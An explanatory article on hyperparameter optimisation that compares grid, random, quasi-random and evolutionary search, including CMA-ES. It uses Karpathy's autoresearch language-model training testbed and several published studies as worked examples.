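# Hyperparameter optimisation by grid search and genetic algorithms, and how much of machine-learning design automated search can improve

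## Hyperparameters, and what a search for them needs

A hyperparameter is a setting that a person or program fixes outside the training procedure, while parameters are adjusted by training itself. Examples are the number of layers in a neural network and the size of the steps by which training changes the network. Hyperparameter optimisation is the automated search for good hyperparameter values. The simplest methods try every point on a grid or draw values at random. Genetic algorithms create new settings from the better members of a population of settings. In the newest approach, a language model rewrites the training code, runs it and chooses what to try next.

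Hyperparameter optimisation is older than modern machine learning. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1951 statistical method for planning experiments, and its evolutionary methods to work on problem solving in the 1960s. Even so, when random search drew wide attention in 2012, most practitioners still tuned hyperparameters by hand or by grid search.

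The choice of hyperparameter values can matter as much as the choice of model. Yogatama and colleagues showed this in 2015 on a sentiment task, judging whether product reviews are positive or negative. Franceschi and colleagues report that Yogatama's team tuned seven hyperparameters of logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, and reached 91.56% accuracy. Two convolutional neural networks, then the state of the art, scored 91.58% and 92.22%. The team did well partly because its search covered how the program turns text into numerical features, which other researchers had fixed in advance. A published ranking of two methods may therefore reflect how well each was tuned rather than which is better.

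### Parameters, hyperparameters and data

Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, put the distinction compactly: parameters are an output of the learning algorithm and hyperparameters are an input to it. In a neural network the parameters are the weights, often millions or billions of numbers. Training repeatedly takes some examples, measures the model's error on them (the loss), computes the gradient *g*, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights *w* the other way. In its simplest form one such update is

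w ← w − η(g + δw)

Here η is the learning rate, the size of the step. Training is slow if η is too small and unstable if it is too large. The weight decay δ pulls every weight towards zero, which discourages needlessly extreme solutions. Batch size is the number of examples (or, for language models, often the amount of text) used to compute each gradient. Larger batches give a steadier gradient but need more computation per step. Depth is the number of layers. The optimiser is the whole update rule, and most current ones are more elaborate than the line above. AdamW, for instance, scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

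Practitioners divide their data into three parts. They use the training data to fit the model's parameters. They use the validation data, which they keep out of training, to compare configurations, where a configuration is one complete assignment of values to the hyperparameters being searched. They set the test data aside until the search is over, then use them to evaluate the chosen configuration. They need this separate evaluation because the best of many validation scores is partly due to luck, so it overstates how well that configuration performs.

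### A problem inside a problem

Write λ for a configuration, Λ for the search space (the set of configurations the search may try), D for the training data and V for the validation data. Let A(D, λ) be the model that the learning algorithm returns when it runs on D under λ, and let M measure a model's error. The task, in the formulation of Franceschi and colleagues, is then

minimise f(λ) = M(A(D, λ), V) over all λ in Λ

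The search is difficult because each evaluation of f(λ) requires computing A(D, λ), which means training a model. Training is itself an optimisation, of the weights to minimise training loss, so each step of the outer search contains a complete inner optimisation.

The two levels cannot be merged by minimising over weights and hyperparameters together on the training data, as the logistic regression example shows. Its training objective is the average loss plus a penalty, λΩ(w), where Ω(w) measures the size of the weights and is never negative. For any given weights, reducing λ never raises this sum. A joint minimisation therefore drives λ to its lowest permitted value, 0.00001 in that experiment, whatever the data. This almost removes the penalty, which was meant to limit the model's complexity. Judging whether the penalty was worth having requires data that the training procedure has not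 fitted.

### Why the search is hard

A search first needs enough computing time to run its trials. A trial is one training run, or part of one, together with the resulting score. Franceschi and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, which takes more than two hours to train on a small image collection using a modest rented cloud machine. A hundred such trials in sequence would take more than eight days, and large language models need far more computation.

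The scores are also noisy. Training usually starts from random weights and reads the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so the same configuration gets different scores with different seeds. In preliminary experiments, *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) ranked many candidate schedules (ways of varying the learning rate during training) by their average score over 100 seeds. A ranking from a single seed missed 41% of the top 100 schedules. A ranking from ten seeds missed 25%, and one from a fresh set of 100 seeds still missed 17%. Some noise remains even when the seed is fixed. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a study of language models that tune the training of a small GPT, notes that repeating the same recipe with the same seed gives slightly different losses because graphics processors (GPUs) are not deterministic.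 This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds.

Ordinary training can handle millions of parameters because the gradient gives a direction for changing each one. Hyperparameter search usually has no such gradient. Klein, Rakotoarison and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source Training Dataset for Foundation Models for Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe it as black-box optimisation, in which one can only submit a configuration and read off a score. For continuous hyperparameters, and under additional assumptions about the training procedure, it is possible to differentiate the validation loss through training. But the number of layers must be a whole number, so a slope with respect to it has no direct meaning.

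The search space is often irregular. Some hyperparameters are categorical, such as the choice between two forms of penalty, and their values have no order. Bischl and colleagues warn against the common habit of coding such options as 1, 2, 3, because methods that rely on distances between configurations will then treat option 1 as closer to option 2 than to option 3. Other hyperparameters are conditional, such as the width of the fifth layer, which exists only if the network has at least five layers. For these reasons, the practical aim is usually to find a reasonably good configuration soon rather than a proven optimum.

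### What a person supplies before the search starts

Before an automated search can begin, someone must choose which hyperparameters to search and fix the rest, often at software defaults whose origin nobody documented. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that an algorithm can only find configurations that are in its search space.

Each numerical hyperparameter then needs a range. A narrow range may exclude the good values, while a wide one wastes trials on bad ones, and the waste compounds with each added hyperparameter. If half of the range makes training fail for each of five hyperparameters, only one configuration in 32 avoids every failure. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) recommends checking after the search whether the best value lies near the edge of its range. If it does, better values may lie outside.

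The scale on which the trials are spread matters as much as the range. *PyHopper* (2022), which describes a tuning package, gives the example of a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1. If a program draws values uniformly from this interval, about 90% of them lie above 0.01 and only about 1% lie below 0.001, although that lower region spans two of the four factors of ten. If the program instead draws an exponent uniformly between −5 and −1 and raises 10 to that power, each factor of ten receives a quarter of the trials.

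It makes sense to search learning rates on a logarithmic scale because their effect depends roughly on ratios. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* observes that 0.01 and 0.011 will probably give very similar results, while 0.001 and 0.002 may give quite different ones, though the difference is 0.001 in both pairs. The same applies to some whole-number settings. Bischl and colleagues note that in a classifier that looks at the *k* most similar past cases, going from 2 cases to 3 matters more than going from 102 to 103. Momentum, the share of the previous step that carries over into the next, is normally searched on a linear scale.

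The search also needs an objective, the number it tries to lower or raise. Validation loss is the usual choice, but the speed or memory use of the finished model can also be used. For AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, the objective was one configuration's win rate against another, which tuning raised from 50% to 66.5%. The objective doesn't have to be smooth, because the search uses only its value.

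Finally, a search needs a budget. Bischl and colleagues suggest a rough rule of 50 to 100 trials per hyperparameter, but acknowledge that in practice people nearly always set the limit by convenience and intuition. A search can instead stop when progress stalls, but this is risky with methods that explore widely, because their best score can stay flat for a long time and then improve abruptly.

### The autoresearch testbed

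Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, a small public code base from March 2026, shows these decisions in practice. It trains a language model of about 50 million parameters on a single GPU, and is designed to let a language-model agent experiment overnight without supervision. One file, which stays fixed, holds the data preparation and the scoring. A second, `train.py`, contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. The human writes the agent's instructions in a third.

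Every training run lasts five minutes, excluding start-up, which allows about twelve experiments an hour. The fixed time makes very different changes comparable on one machine. For example, a larger model may learn more from each step but completes fewer steps, and its score reflects both effects. Scores from different hardware are not comparable, because a faster GPU fits more training into five minutes.

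The score is validation loss in bits per byte (BPB), and lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, or token. BPB is the sum of the negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities, divided by the length of the text in bytes. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps the score from depending on how finely the vocabulary splits the text. The unmodified code scores about 0.991. A raw byte takes eight bits, so a model with this score could in principle compress the validation text to about an eighth of its size.

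Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, turned this code into a conventional search problem in order to compare classical methods with language models. To keep their own preferences out of the selection, they had a program read `train.py` and collect every top-level constant with a name in capitals and a literal value. This produced 14 hyperparameters, 13 numerical and one categorical. Eight of them show the variety:

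| Hyperparameter | What it sets | Range | Scale | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPTH | Number of layers | 4–24 | linear | 8 |
| ASPECT_RATIO | Width of the model per layer of depth | 32–128 | linear | 64 |
| DEVICE_BATCH_SIZE | Sequences the GPU processes at once | 32–256 | log | 128 |
| TOTAL_BATCH_SIZE | Tokens behind each update | 65,536–2,097,152 | log | 524,288 |
| MATRIX_LR | Learning rate for the weight matrices | 0.005–0.2 | log | 0.04 |
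| WEIGHT_DECAY | Pull of the weights towards zero | 0–0.5 | linear | 0.2 |
| WARMDOWN_RATIO | Share of training spent lowering the learning rate | 0.1–0.8 | linear | 0.5 |
| WINDOW_PATTERN | Which layers see the full context and which only part | six patterns | categorical | SSSL |

The settings interact. The width of the model is depth times aspect ratio, according to *base train*, a documentation page for nanochat, the larger project from which Karpathy derived autoresearch. The default width is therefore 8 × 64 = 512, and the largest configuration in the table has a width of 24 × 128 = 3,072. The number of weights in the layers grows with depth times the square of width, so the largest configuration has about 108 times as many as the default. Of the configurations drawn at random, 56% exceeded the GPU's memory. Ferreira and colleagues gave each such failure a score of 100, far worse than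 any real result, to steer the search methods away from such configurations.

Each method had 24 hours, enough for 288 full trials. The rule of thumb of 50 to 100 trials per hyperparameter would require 700 to 1,400 trials, or roughly 58 to 117 hours. Noise is also a concern in runs this short. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.038 BPB between seeds for a version of autoresearch on an Apple desktop computer, and could not establish whether a change of learning rate had helped. But that machine completed only about 20 updates in five minutes, so the figure is weak evidence of the noise on a data-centre GPU.

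A program selected the 14 hyperparameters, but people set their ranges, which Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge took some domain knowledge. On a log scale, the midpoint of the range for MATRIX_LR is about 0.032, close to Karpathy's default of 0.04, so even a method with no information about language models starts its search around a value that a person had already found to work. The search space also depends on which settings Karpathy chose to write as named constants. His code trains with AdamW and a newer optimiser called Muon, and the search space includes their learning rates but no option to replace either optimiser, which an agent with permission to edit `train.py` can do.

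## Running a grid search or a random search

Grid search and random search both choose configurations without using the scores of earlier trials, so all the trials can run at once if enough machines are free. A researcher can also change the objective afterwards and pick a new winner from the same trials. *Quasi-random search*, part of Google's tuning guide, lists this as an advantage of all such methods. Grid search and random search differ only in which configurations they try.

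### The grid and its cost

To run a grid search, a person lists a few values for each hyperparameter. A program then trains a model with every combination and returns the configuration with the best validation score. Franceschi and colleagues trace the procedure to Fisher's work on the design of experiments in the 1930s, where it was called factorial design. The values should be evenly spaced on the scale that suits the hyperparameter. In the autoresearch search space, three evenly spaced values would be 4, 14 and 24 for DEPTH, and 0.005, 0.032 and 0.2 for MATRIX_LR, which has a logarithmic scale.

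The number of trials is the product of the lengths of the lists. With k values for each of d hyperparameters, it is k^d, so it grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters. Three values for each of the 14 autoresearch hyperparameters give 3^14 = 4,782,969 trials. At five minutes each, they would take one GPU about 45 years. About 16,600 GPUs could finish them in a day, but the total computation would be the same. Even this grid would be coarse. Neighbouring learning rates would differ by a factor of more than six, and three of the six window patterns would be missing.

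The table shows how fine a grid would fit into the 288 full trials that Ferreira and colleagues could run in their budget.

| Hyperparameters searched | Values for each | Trials used | Trials needed for one more value each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 256 | 289 |
| 3 | 6 | 216 | 343 |
| 5 | 3 | 243 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 2 | 256 | 6,561 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 16,384 |

With two hyperparameters, the grid is fine enough for most purposes, since 16 values of MATRIX_LR would be only about 28% apart. With eight, it tests only two values of each and gives no information about the values in between. Anyone who wants a fine grid therefore has to search only two or three hyperparameters and fix the others, and cannot tell from the results whether the fixed values were bad.

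### Drawing configurations at random

Random search needs a distribution for each hyperparameter instead of a list of values. For autoresearch, the program could draw DEPTH as a whole number from 4 to 24, pick one of the six window patterns with equal probability, and draw MATRIX_LR uniformly on a logarithmic scale. For each trial, it draws a value from each distribution independently and trains a model with those values. It repeats this until the budget runs out, then returns the best configuration it has tried. In 288 trials, random search tests 288 different learning rates, while the five-dimensional grid in the table tests three.

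Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explained why this variety helps. Suppose the score f(x, y) depends on two hyperparameters, but y hardly matters, so that f(x, y) ≈ g(x). A three-by-three grid tests only three values of x, three times each, while nine random trials test nine values. In general, a grid with k values for each of d hyperparameters uses each value in k^(d−1) trials, so the five-dimensional grid tests each of its three learning rates 81 times.

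Bergstra and Bengio say that a function of many hyperparameters has a low effective dimensionality if it depends mainly on a few of them. Each irrelevant hyperparameter multiplies the number of trials in a grid, but random search needs no extra trials because it samples values of the important hyperparameters just as it would if it searched only those.

Building the grid from only the important hyperparameters works if someone knows which they are, but Bergstra and Bengio found that the important ones differ from one data set to the next, even among similar tasks.

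### Experiments on random search and effective dimensionality

Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with grid searches that Larochelle and colleagues had published in 2007. The models were small neural networks with one hidden layer. The eight data sets contained 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, some of them rotated or placed on distracting backgrounds, and of simple shapes to classify as tall or wide, or as convex or not. The earlier grids had used 100 trials on average. Bergstra and Bengio drew 256 random configurations of seven hyperparameters for each data set. Because the draws were independent, the researchers could also split them into smaller searches, such as 32 searches of 8 trials, to see how much the outcome depended on luck.

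Random searches of 8 trials matched or beat the grids of about 100. Bergstra and Bengio then enlarged the search space with several ways of processing the images before training, most of which made the models worse. Random search then needed 32 trials to beat the original grids consistently, but with 64 or more it found better models than it had in the smaller space. Adding four levels of one such processing step to a grid would have increased it from about 100 trials to about 500.

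They did not rerun the grids, and their random draws covered only roughly the same region, so part of the gain may come from differences between the two sets of experiments. But their scoring method slightly understated the best model's accuracy, and such details could not easily explain a twelvefold saving in trials.

To check the explanation, they fitted a statistical model that predicted the score from the hyperparameters and estimated how quickly the score changed with each one. Between one and four of the seven mattered, depending on the data set. The learning rate mattered on every data set. The size of the hidden layer also mattered on one, the weight penalty on another, and the schedule for lowering the learning rate on a third. Two random trials were often enough for a reasonable result when only one or two hyperparameters mattered, but the search consistently needed at least eight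 when three or four did.

Random search did less well on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network with up to 32 hyperparameters. A grid with two values for each of 32 hyperparameters would require more than four billion trials. Larochelle's team had instead combined small grids with their own judgement, using 41 trials on average. With 128 random trials, Bergstra and Bengio found a better model on one data set, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. Larochelle's team had adjusted each round of trials to the results of the last, which made up for the inefficiency of the grids.

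More recent networks also have low effective dimensionality. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained three image classifiers from different periods about 500 times each, drawing the values of seven hyperparameters at random. They estimated that the effective number of hyperparameters was two for all three classifiers. For two versions of the language model DeBERTa, with five hyperparameters and 1,024 runs each, the estimate was one. Since the number stayed the same when the architecture changed, they suggest that it depends more on the set of hyperparameters than on the model.

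Their theory also connects this number to the speed of random search. Near the best configuration, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. The configurations whose loss is within ε of the best possible therefore fill a region whose width is proportional to √ε in each direction that matters. If there are m such directions, the probability that a random draw falls in the region is

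P(loss within ε of the best) ∝ ε^(m/2)

Halving the remaining gap thus takes 2^(m/2) times as many trials. That is twice as many if m is 2, four times as many if m is 4, and would be 128 times as many if all 14 autoresearch hyperparameters mattered independently. This holds until the gap is too small to distinguish from seed noise.

This newer evidence supports random search more directly than it counts against grids. Lourie and colleagues counted directions in the search space, and one direction can combine several hyperparameters, such as a rise in one with a fall in another. A grid wastes trials when the unimportant directions run along its axes. Bergstra and Bengio note that a grid could be about as efficient as random draws if those directions ran diagonally.

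### The 60-trial rule

A common rule of thumb is that 60 random trials are enough. Call a configuration good if it belongs to the best 5% of the search space, where a region's share is the probability that a draw lands in it. One random draw misses this region with probability 0.95. Independent draws all miss it with probability 0.95 multiplied by itself once per draw, so the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is

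1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954

Random search needs at least 59 trials for a 95% chance of finding one of the best 5% of configurations. For the best 1%, it needs 299, slightly more than the autoresearch budget. The formula is convenient because it does not depend on the number of hyperparameters. Sixty autoresearch trials would take five hours.

However, the calculation only covers a configuration's rank within the search space, and a high-ranking configuration can still score badly. If every learning rate in the range is far too small, even the best 5% of configurations will perform poorly. Crashes weaken the result further. In the autoresearch space, 56% of configurations run out of memory, so the best 5% of all configurations are the best 11% of those that run.

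Good configurations may also make up much less than 5% of the space, and their share can shrink as the number of important hyperparameters grows. Franceschi and colleagues consider a case in which each important hyperparameter must fall in a particular half of its range. With three such hyperparameters, one draw in eight succeeds, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes 23 trials. By the same formula, eight hyperparameters require 766 trials and 14 require about 49,000. For the deep belief networks, a search of 128 trials had a 99.9% chance of including a configuration from the best 5%, yet it did worse than the experts on three of the eight data sets.

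Finally, the formula gives the chance of trying a good configuration, not of recognising it among noisy scores.

### Spreading the trials more evenly

Randomly drawn points form clumps and leave gaps. Four random points in a square land one in each quarter only about 9% of the time, and eight random points in a cube land one in each eighth 0.24% of the time. Quasi-random search instead uses a sequence of points designed to fill the gaps, while still trying many different values of each hyperparameter.

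In the basic construction, the program writes each trial number in binary and reverses the digits after the binary point. Trials 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 1, 10, 11 and 100 in binary, become 0.1, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.001, or 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/8 in ordinary notation. Later points fall into the gaps between earlier ones. The program then converts each fraction u into a hyperparameter value. For MATRIX_LR the formula is 0.005 × 40^u, which gives 0.032, 0.013, 0.080 and 0.0079.

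With several hyperparameters, the sequence must also avoid moving them in step. A Sobol sequence uses binary digits for all of them but recombines the digits by a different fixed rule for each. With three hyperparameters, eight successive points can cover all eight parts of the cube made by halving each range. A Halton sequence uses a different number base for each hyperparameter, usually the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on. When there are many hyperparameters, the large bases make some of them move in step. The 13th and 14th, with bases 41 and 43, would both rise from the bottom of their ranges to the top over the first 40 trials. Scrambling, which permutes the digits, removes this pattern. Programs often also shift all the points by the same random amount, wrapping around at the edges, so that a repeated search tests different values.

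As the number of trials grows, quasi-random and random points in theory approach the optimum at about the same rate. But Bousquet, Gelly and colleagues (2017) proved in *Critical Hyper-Parameters* that Halton sequences and the closely related Hammersley sequences rule out the very unlucky searches that miss a large region. They also measured how often a scrambled and shifted Hammersley sequence beat a random search with the same number of trials. When they tuned three hyperparameters of small language models with budgets of at least 25 trials, the sequence won as often as a random search with 13% more trials would have in one setting, and 50% more in another. The 50% figure corresponds to winning about 60% of the comparisons, against 50% by chance.

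Studies disagree about which sequence is best. In Bergstra and Bengio's simulations, where each search had to hit a target filling 1% of the space, Sobol sequences beat random draws by a few percentage points, mostly with 100 to 300 trials. Bousquet and colleagues call Sobol a risky choice and recommend the scrambled Hammersley sequence. For budgets under about ten trials, they prefer Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into as many intervals as there are trials and places one trial in each. Bergstra and Bengio found it no better than random draws, though they tested it on simulated targets rather than trained networks.

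The benefit of quasi-random search also shrinks as hyperparameters are added. Dividing the range of each of 14 hyperparameters in half gives 16,384 combinations, so 288 quasi-random points leave most of them empty, much as random points do. Crashes also do more damage to a quasi-random search than to a random one, because each failed trial leaves a gap in the pattern. Google prefers quasi-random search for exploring a new problem, but regards ordinary random draws as only slightly less efficient.

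### When a grid is the better choice

With one or two hyperparameters, a grid search takes little compute, leaves no large gaps and is slightly more efficient than random draws. Google accepts grids for this many hyperparameters but not for more.

A grid also suits a researcher who wants to know how the score changes with a hyperparameter, not only which value is best. Evenly spaced values give an easy-to-read curve. Repeating each value wastes trials when the goal is to find the single best configuration, but here it helps to average out noise. Researchers use very large grids this way to fit formulas that predict good settings for bigger models.

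To study one hyperparameter while others also need tuning, Bergstra and Bengio recommend a mixed design. The experimenter chooses that hyperparameter's values deliberately, draws one set of random configurations for the others, and uses the same set at each value. For example, comparing four depths with 72 configurations of the remaining settings would use exactly the 288 autoresearch trials. It would show the best result at each depth, with every depth tested on the same configurations.

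Reproducibility is another argument for grids, though a weaker one. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) describes random search as harder to reproduce than grid search and warns that it can miss values of categorical hyperparameters. Anyone can rebuild a grid from its published lists of values, whereas repeating a random search exactly requires the seed and the same software, or a record of every configuration. Bergstra and Bengio nevertheless count random search as reproducible, and publishing the configurations is enough to make it so. The risk of missing a category is serious only in short searches. Ten random trials have a 73% chance of missing at least one of the six window patterns, while 60 trials almost certainly test them all. Lourie and colleagues suggest dividing the trials evenly among the categories when there are only a few.

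Random search is easier than grid search to run on unreliable or shared machines. A researcher can stop it at any time, add trials when more computers become available, or drop failed trials, and the result is still a valid random search. A grid search stopped halfway may have covered only the lower half of one hyperparameter's range.

### Signs of a bad search and how to repair it

A search always returns the best configuration it tried, even if the search space was badly chosen. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* therefore recommends plotting every trial's score against each hyperparameter before drawing conclusions.

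If the best trials cluster at one end of a range, the fix is to extend the range in that direction and search again. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Hyperparameter Tuning* calls this manual grid search when it starts from a small grid. When there are many hyperparameters, a single best trial near an edge is poor evidence that a range is too narrow. In a random search over the 13 numerical autoresearch settings, any given trial has a 75% chance of lying within 5% of an edge on at least one of them. A cluster of good trials is more convincing. Some edges are also real limits. Weight decay, for example, cannot sensibly go below zero. And if the good learning rates stop just where training begins to fail, raising the upper limit will not help until training is made stable at higher rates.

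If many trials crash, either the search space is wrong or the code has a bug. In the autoresearch experiments, a configuration that ran out of memory failed in under 30 seconds, so random search got through about 568 trials in 24 hours instead of 288. Only about 250 of them trained a model, and the best one improved only slightly on the default configuration. Lowering the upper limits would prevent crashes but would also remove usable configurations, because memory depends on several settings together. For example, a 24-layer model may fit if it is narrow. Google suggests that re-expressing the search space is sometimes necessary. In these experiments, the number of weights in the layers grows with the cube of DEPTH times the square of ASPECT_RATIO. One could therefore search over depth and total size, cap the size at what the GPU can hold, and compute the aspect ratio from the two.

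The third problem is that the best value of one hyperparameter can change with the value of another. Tuning one setting at a time takes few trials, at most 42 for three values of each of 14 hyperparameters, but it finds the best combination only if the settings don't interact. One can detect interactions by splitting the trials into groups, such as shallow and deep models, and comparing their learning-rate plots. Google advises tuning the learning rate separately for each number of layers, and warns that the best weight decay usually depends on the size of the model.

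Searching interacting settings together is the general solution, but a change of variables can sometimes remove much of the interaction. In the simplest update rule, each step shrinks the weights by the fraction ηδ, where η is the learning rate and δ is the weight decay. If the model needs a certain amount of shrinkage per step, doubling η halves the best δ. The search can instead draw η and the product ηδ, then compute δ from them, so that the best value of the product stays roughly the same when η changes.

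It is harder to tell whether a search ran too few trials. The simplest check is to count how many trials came close to the best score. If only one did, another search of the same size might well miss that region of the search space. Google simulated repeated searches by resampling 100 trials of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. The best result varied much more between searches of 6 trials than between searches of 20. Even with 20 trials, the difference between a lucky and an unlucky search was probably larger than the variation from retraining one configuration with new seeds, which was about 0.1 percentage points on an error rate of 23%.

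## Running a genetic or other evolutionary search

Unlike grid search and random search, an evolutionary search uses earlier scores. It keeps a population of configurations, or a probability distribution over them, and produces new candidates from those that scored well. It therefore must run in rounds, called generations, and the number of generations a budget allows matters as much as the number of trials.

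### One generation of a genetic algorithm

A toy problem with two hyperparameters shows the steps. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the learning rate and d the number of layers, and suppose that training always returns the loss

loss(x, d) = (x + 2)² + 0.01(d − 10)²

The best configuration is a learning rate of 0.01 (x = −2) with 10 layers, where the loss is zero. In a real search, the formula would be unknown.

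The first decision is the encoding, the form in which the program stores a configuration. Here it is the pair (x, d), with x between −5 and 0 and d a whole number from 2 to 24. The program then draws an initial population at random and evaluates it:

| Configuration | x | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 | 12 | 4.04 |
| B | −3.0 | 6 | 1.16 |
| C | −2.5 | 20 | 1.25 |
| D | −1.2 | 16 | 1.00 |
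| E | −0.5 | 9 | 2.26 |
| F | −3.6 | 22 | 4.00 |

The program then selects parents. In a tournament of size two, it draws two configurations at random, and the one with the lower loss becomes a parent. Suppose that in four tournaments B beats F, C beats A, D beats B, and E beats A. E ranks fourth of six but becomes a parent because it was drawn against A, which has a higher loss.

Crossover combines parents by swapping some of their values. Here the program pairs B with C and D with E, and swaps the depths within each pair to make two children per pair. Mutation then changes each child slightly, in this example by adding a normally distributed number with standard deviation 0.3 to x and a whole number between −2 and 2 to d.

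| Parents | Child after crossover | Child after mutation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | (−3.0, 20) | (−3.2, 19) | 2.25 |
| B and C | (−2.5, 6) | (−2.2, 7) | 0.13 |
| D and E | (−1.2, 9) | (−1.3, 11) | 0.50 |
| D and E | (−0.5, 16) | (−0.9, 16) | 1.57 |

In the last step, replacement, the program keeps the two best old configurations, D and B, and replaces the other four with the children. The best loss has fallen from 1.00 to 0.13 and the average from about 2.3 to 1.1. This took ten trials, six for the first population and four for the children. Ten random trials would find a loss of 0.13 or lower about 30% of the time, so this example run is fairly lucky but not extraordinary.

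The program repeats selection, crossover, mutation, evaluation and replacement until it has used up its budget. It can also stop when the best score has not improved for several generations, or when the members have become almost identical.

### Population size, selection and mutation width

For a fixed budget, a larger population means fewer generations. With the 288 trials of the autoresearch experiments, a program that replaces the whole population each time could run a population of 12 for 24 generations or one of 96 for three. The first generation is always a random search, so the search with the larger population would use earlier results only twice. But it would start with more variety, and with 96 GPUs it could finish in about the time of three training runs.

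Tournament size sets how strongly the search favours good scores. In a population of 24 with selection but no crossover or mutation, copies of the best member fill about half the population after four generations if each tournament has two entrants, and after two generations if each has four. Large tournaments suit a short search with reliable scores, while small ones give the descendants of mediocre configurations time to improve.

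A suitable mutation width depends on how close the search is to the optimum. For a configuration at x = −2.1, near the optimum at −2, a mutation with standard deviation 0.3 brings x closer only about 25% of the time, because most mutations in the right direction overshoot. With a standard deviation of 0.03, a mutation brings x closer about 50% of the time, but a search starting from x = −4 would need dozens of successful steps to reach the optimum. A common compromise is to begin with wide mutations and narrow them over time.

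Elitism, which means keeping the best members of each generation, prevents crossover and mutation from losing the best configuration found so far. It also makes the population more uniform, so programs usually keep only one or a few members this way.

### When crossover helps and when it does harm

Crossover worked in the toy problem because the loss is a sum of one term for each hyperparameter, so a learning rate that is good at one depth is equally good at any other. C had a fairly good learning rate but a bad depth, and B had a better depth. One swap combined C's learning rate with B's depth.

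Crossover can, however, separate settings that work only together. Suppose a model 768 units wide suits the five-minute autoresearch run, and the population contains two good configurations of that width (DEPTH times ASPECT_RATIO), one with 24 layers and an aspect ratio of 32, the other with 6 layers and an aspect ratio of 128. If they swap aspect ratios, both children may be useless. One is 3,072 units wide and is the largest model in the search space, with 16 times as many weights in its layers as its deeper parent. The other has 6 layers and a width of only 192.

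One simple remedy is to change variables, as in random search. If the program stores width instead of aspect ratio, each child inherits a width of 768 whatever depth it gets. Another is to have crossover average the parents' values instead of swapping them. On a logarithmic scale, the average of these two parents has 12 layers and an aspect ratio of 64, which again gives a width of 768. Averaging fails when the parents lie in two separate good regions with a bad one in between.

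If nobody knows which settings interact, it is safer to use crossover for only some of the children and make the rest by mutation alone.

### How a genetic search fails

Premature convergence occurs when the members of the population become alike before the search has found a good region. If every member has 16 layers, crossover can only produce children with 16 layers, and the search depends on mutation to try any other depth. The best score then stays flat, just as it would if the search had succeeded. Plotting the spread of each hyperparameter by generation helps distinguish the two cases. If the spread collapsed while scores were still improving quickly, the search probably converged too early. Restarting from a new population is another check, but it takes more compute. Larger populations, smaller tournaments, wider mutations and a few new random configurations in each generation all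 slow the collapse.

The second problem is that a configuration can score well by luck. Suppose 24 configurations are equally good and their scores vary only because of seed noise. The best of the 24 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations better than the true value. Elitism then preserves that score, and better children may fail to displace it because they were not as lucky. Meanwhile, selection fills the next generation with relatives of a configuration that was no better than the others. Retraining the surviving members with new seeds and averaging their scores corrects this, but it requires extra trials. It is most useful late in a search, when the real differences between members have become small, because early on they are usually much larger than the noise.

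Categorical settings cause a third kind of failure. Mutating them is easy, since the program can pick another category at random. But a small initial population, like a short random search, can miss some categories, and one that mutation introduces later can get an unfair test. For example, if the population has settled on a learning rate that suits one optimiser, a candidate that switches to another optimiser keeps that learning rate, scores badly and is discarded. Letting one mutation change both the optimiser and its learning rate avoids this, as does running a separate population for each category when there are only two or three categories.

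### CMA-ES

In a plain genetic algorithm, the user sets the mutation width, and each hyperparameter mutates independently. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) learns both the width and the direction of its steps. It represents the population by a normal distribution with mean m, overall step size σ and covariance matrix C, which describes the distribution's shape. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) sets out the algorithm in four parts.

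First, the program samples λ candidates:

xₖ = m + σyₖ, where yₖ is drawn from N(0, C), for k = 1, …, λ

It trains a model for each candidate and ranks the scores. The new mean is a weighted average of the best μ candidates, usually half of them:

m ← w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + w_μx₍μ₎

Here x₍₁₎ is the best candidate, and the weights sum to one and decrease from the best candidate to the worst. For the six configurations of the toy problem, Hansen's default weights of about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08 for D, B and C give x = −1.81 and d = 13.5. The formula gives a loss of 0.15 there, far below the loss of D, B or C, because the three lie on different sides of the optimum and their errors partly cancel.

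The third part updates the covariance matrix. Leaving out a refinement that also uses the worst candidates, the rule is

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)C + c₁ppᵀ + c_μ(w₁y₍₁₎y₍₁₎ᵀ + … + w_μy₍μ₎y₍μ₎ᵀ)

The constants c₁ and c_μ are small learning rates. Each term yyᵀ stretches the distribution along the direction of a successful step, which makes similar steps more likely in the next generation. The vector p is a decaying sum of the mean's recent movements, so directions in which the search has moved consistently get extra weight.

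Finally, the program adjusts the step size:

σ ← σ · exp[(c_σ/d_σ)(‖p_σ‖/E‖N(0, I)‖ − 1)]

The vector p_σ is another fading sum of the mean's movements, rescaled so that its expected length is the same in every direction. The denominator is its expected length under random selection, and c_σ and d_σ control how fast σ changes. If successive steps point the same way, the sum is long and σ grows, since fewer, larger steps would cover the same distance, but σ shrinks if the steps cancel one another.

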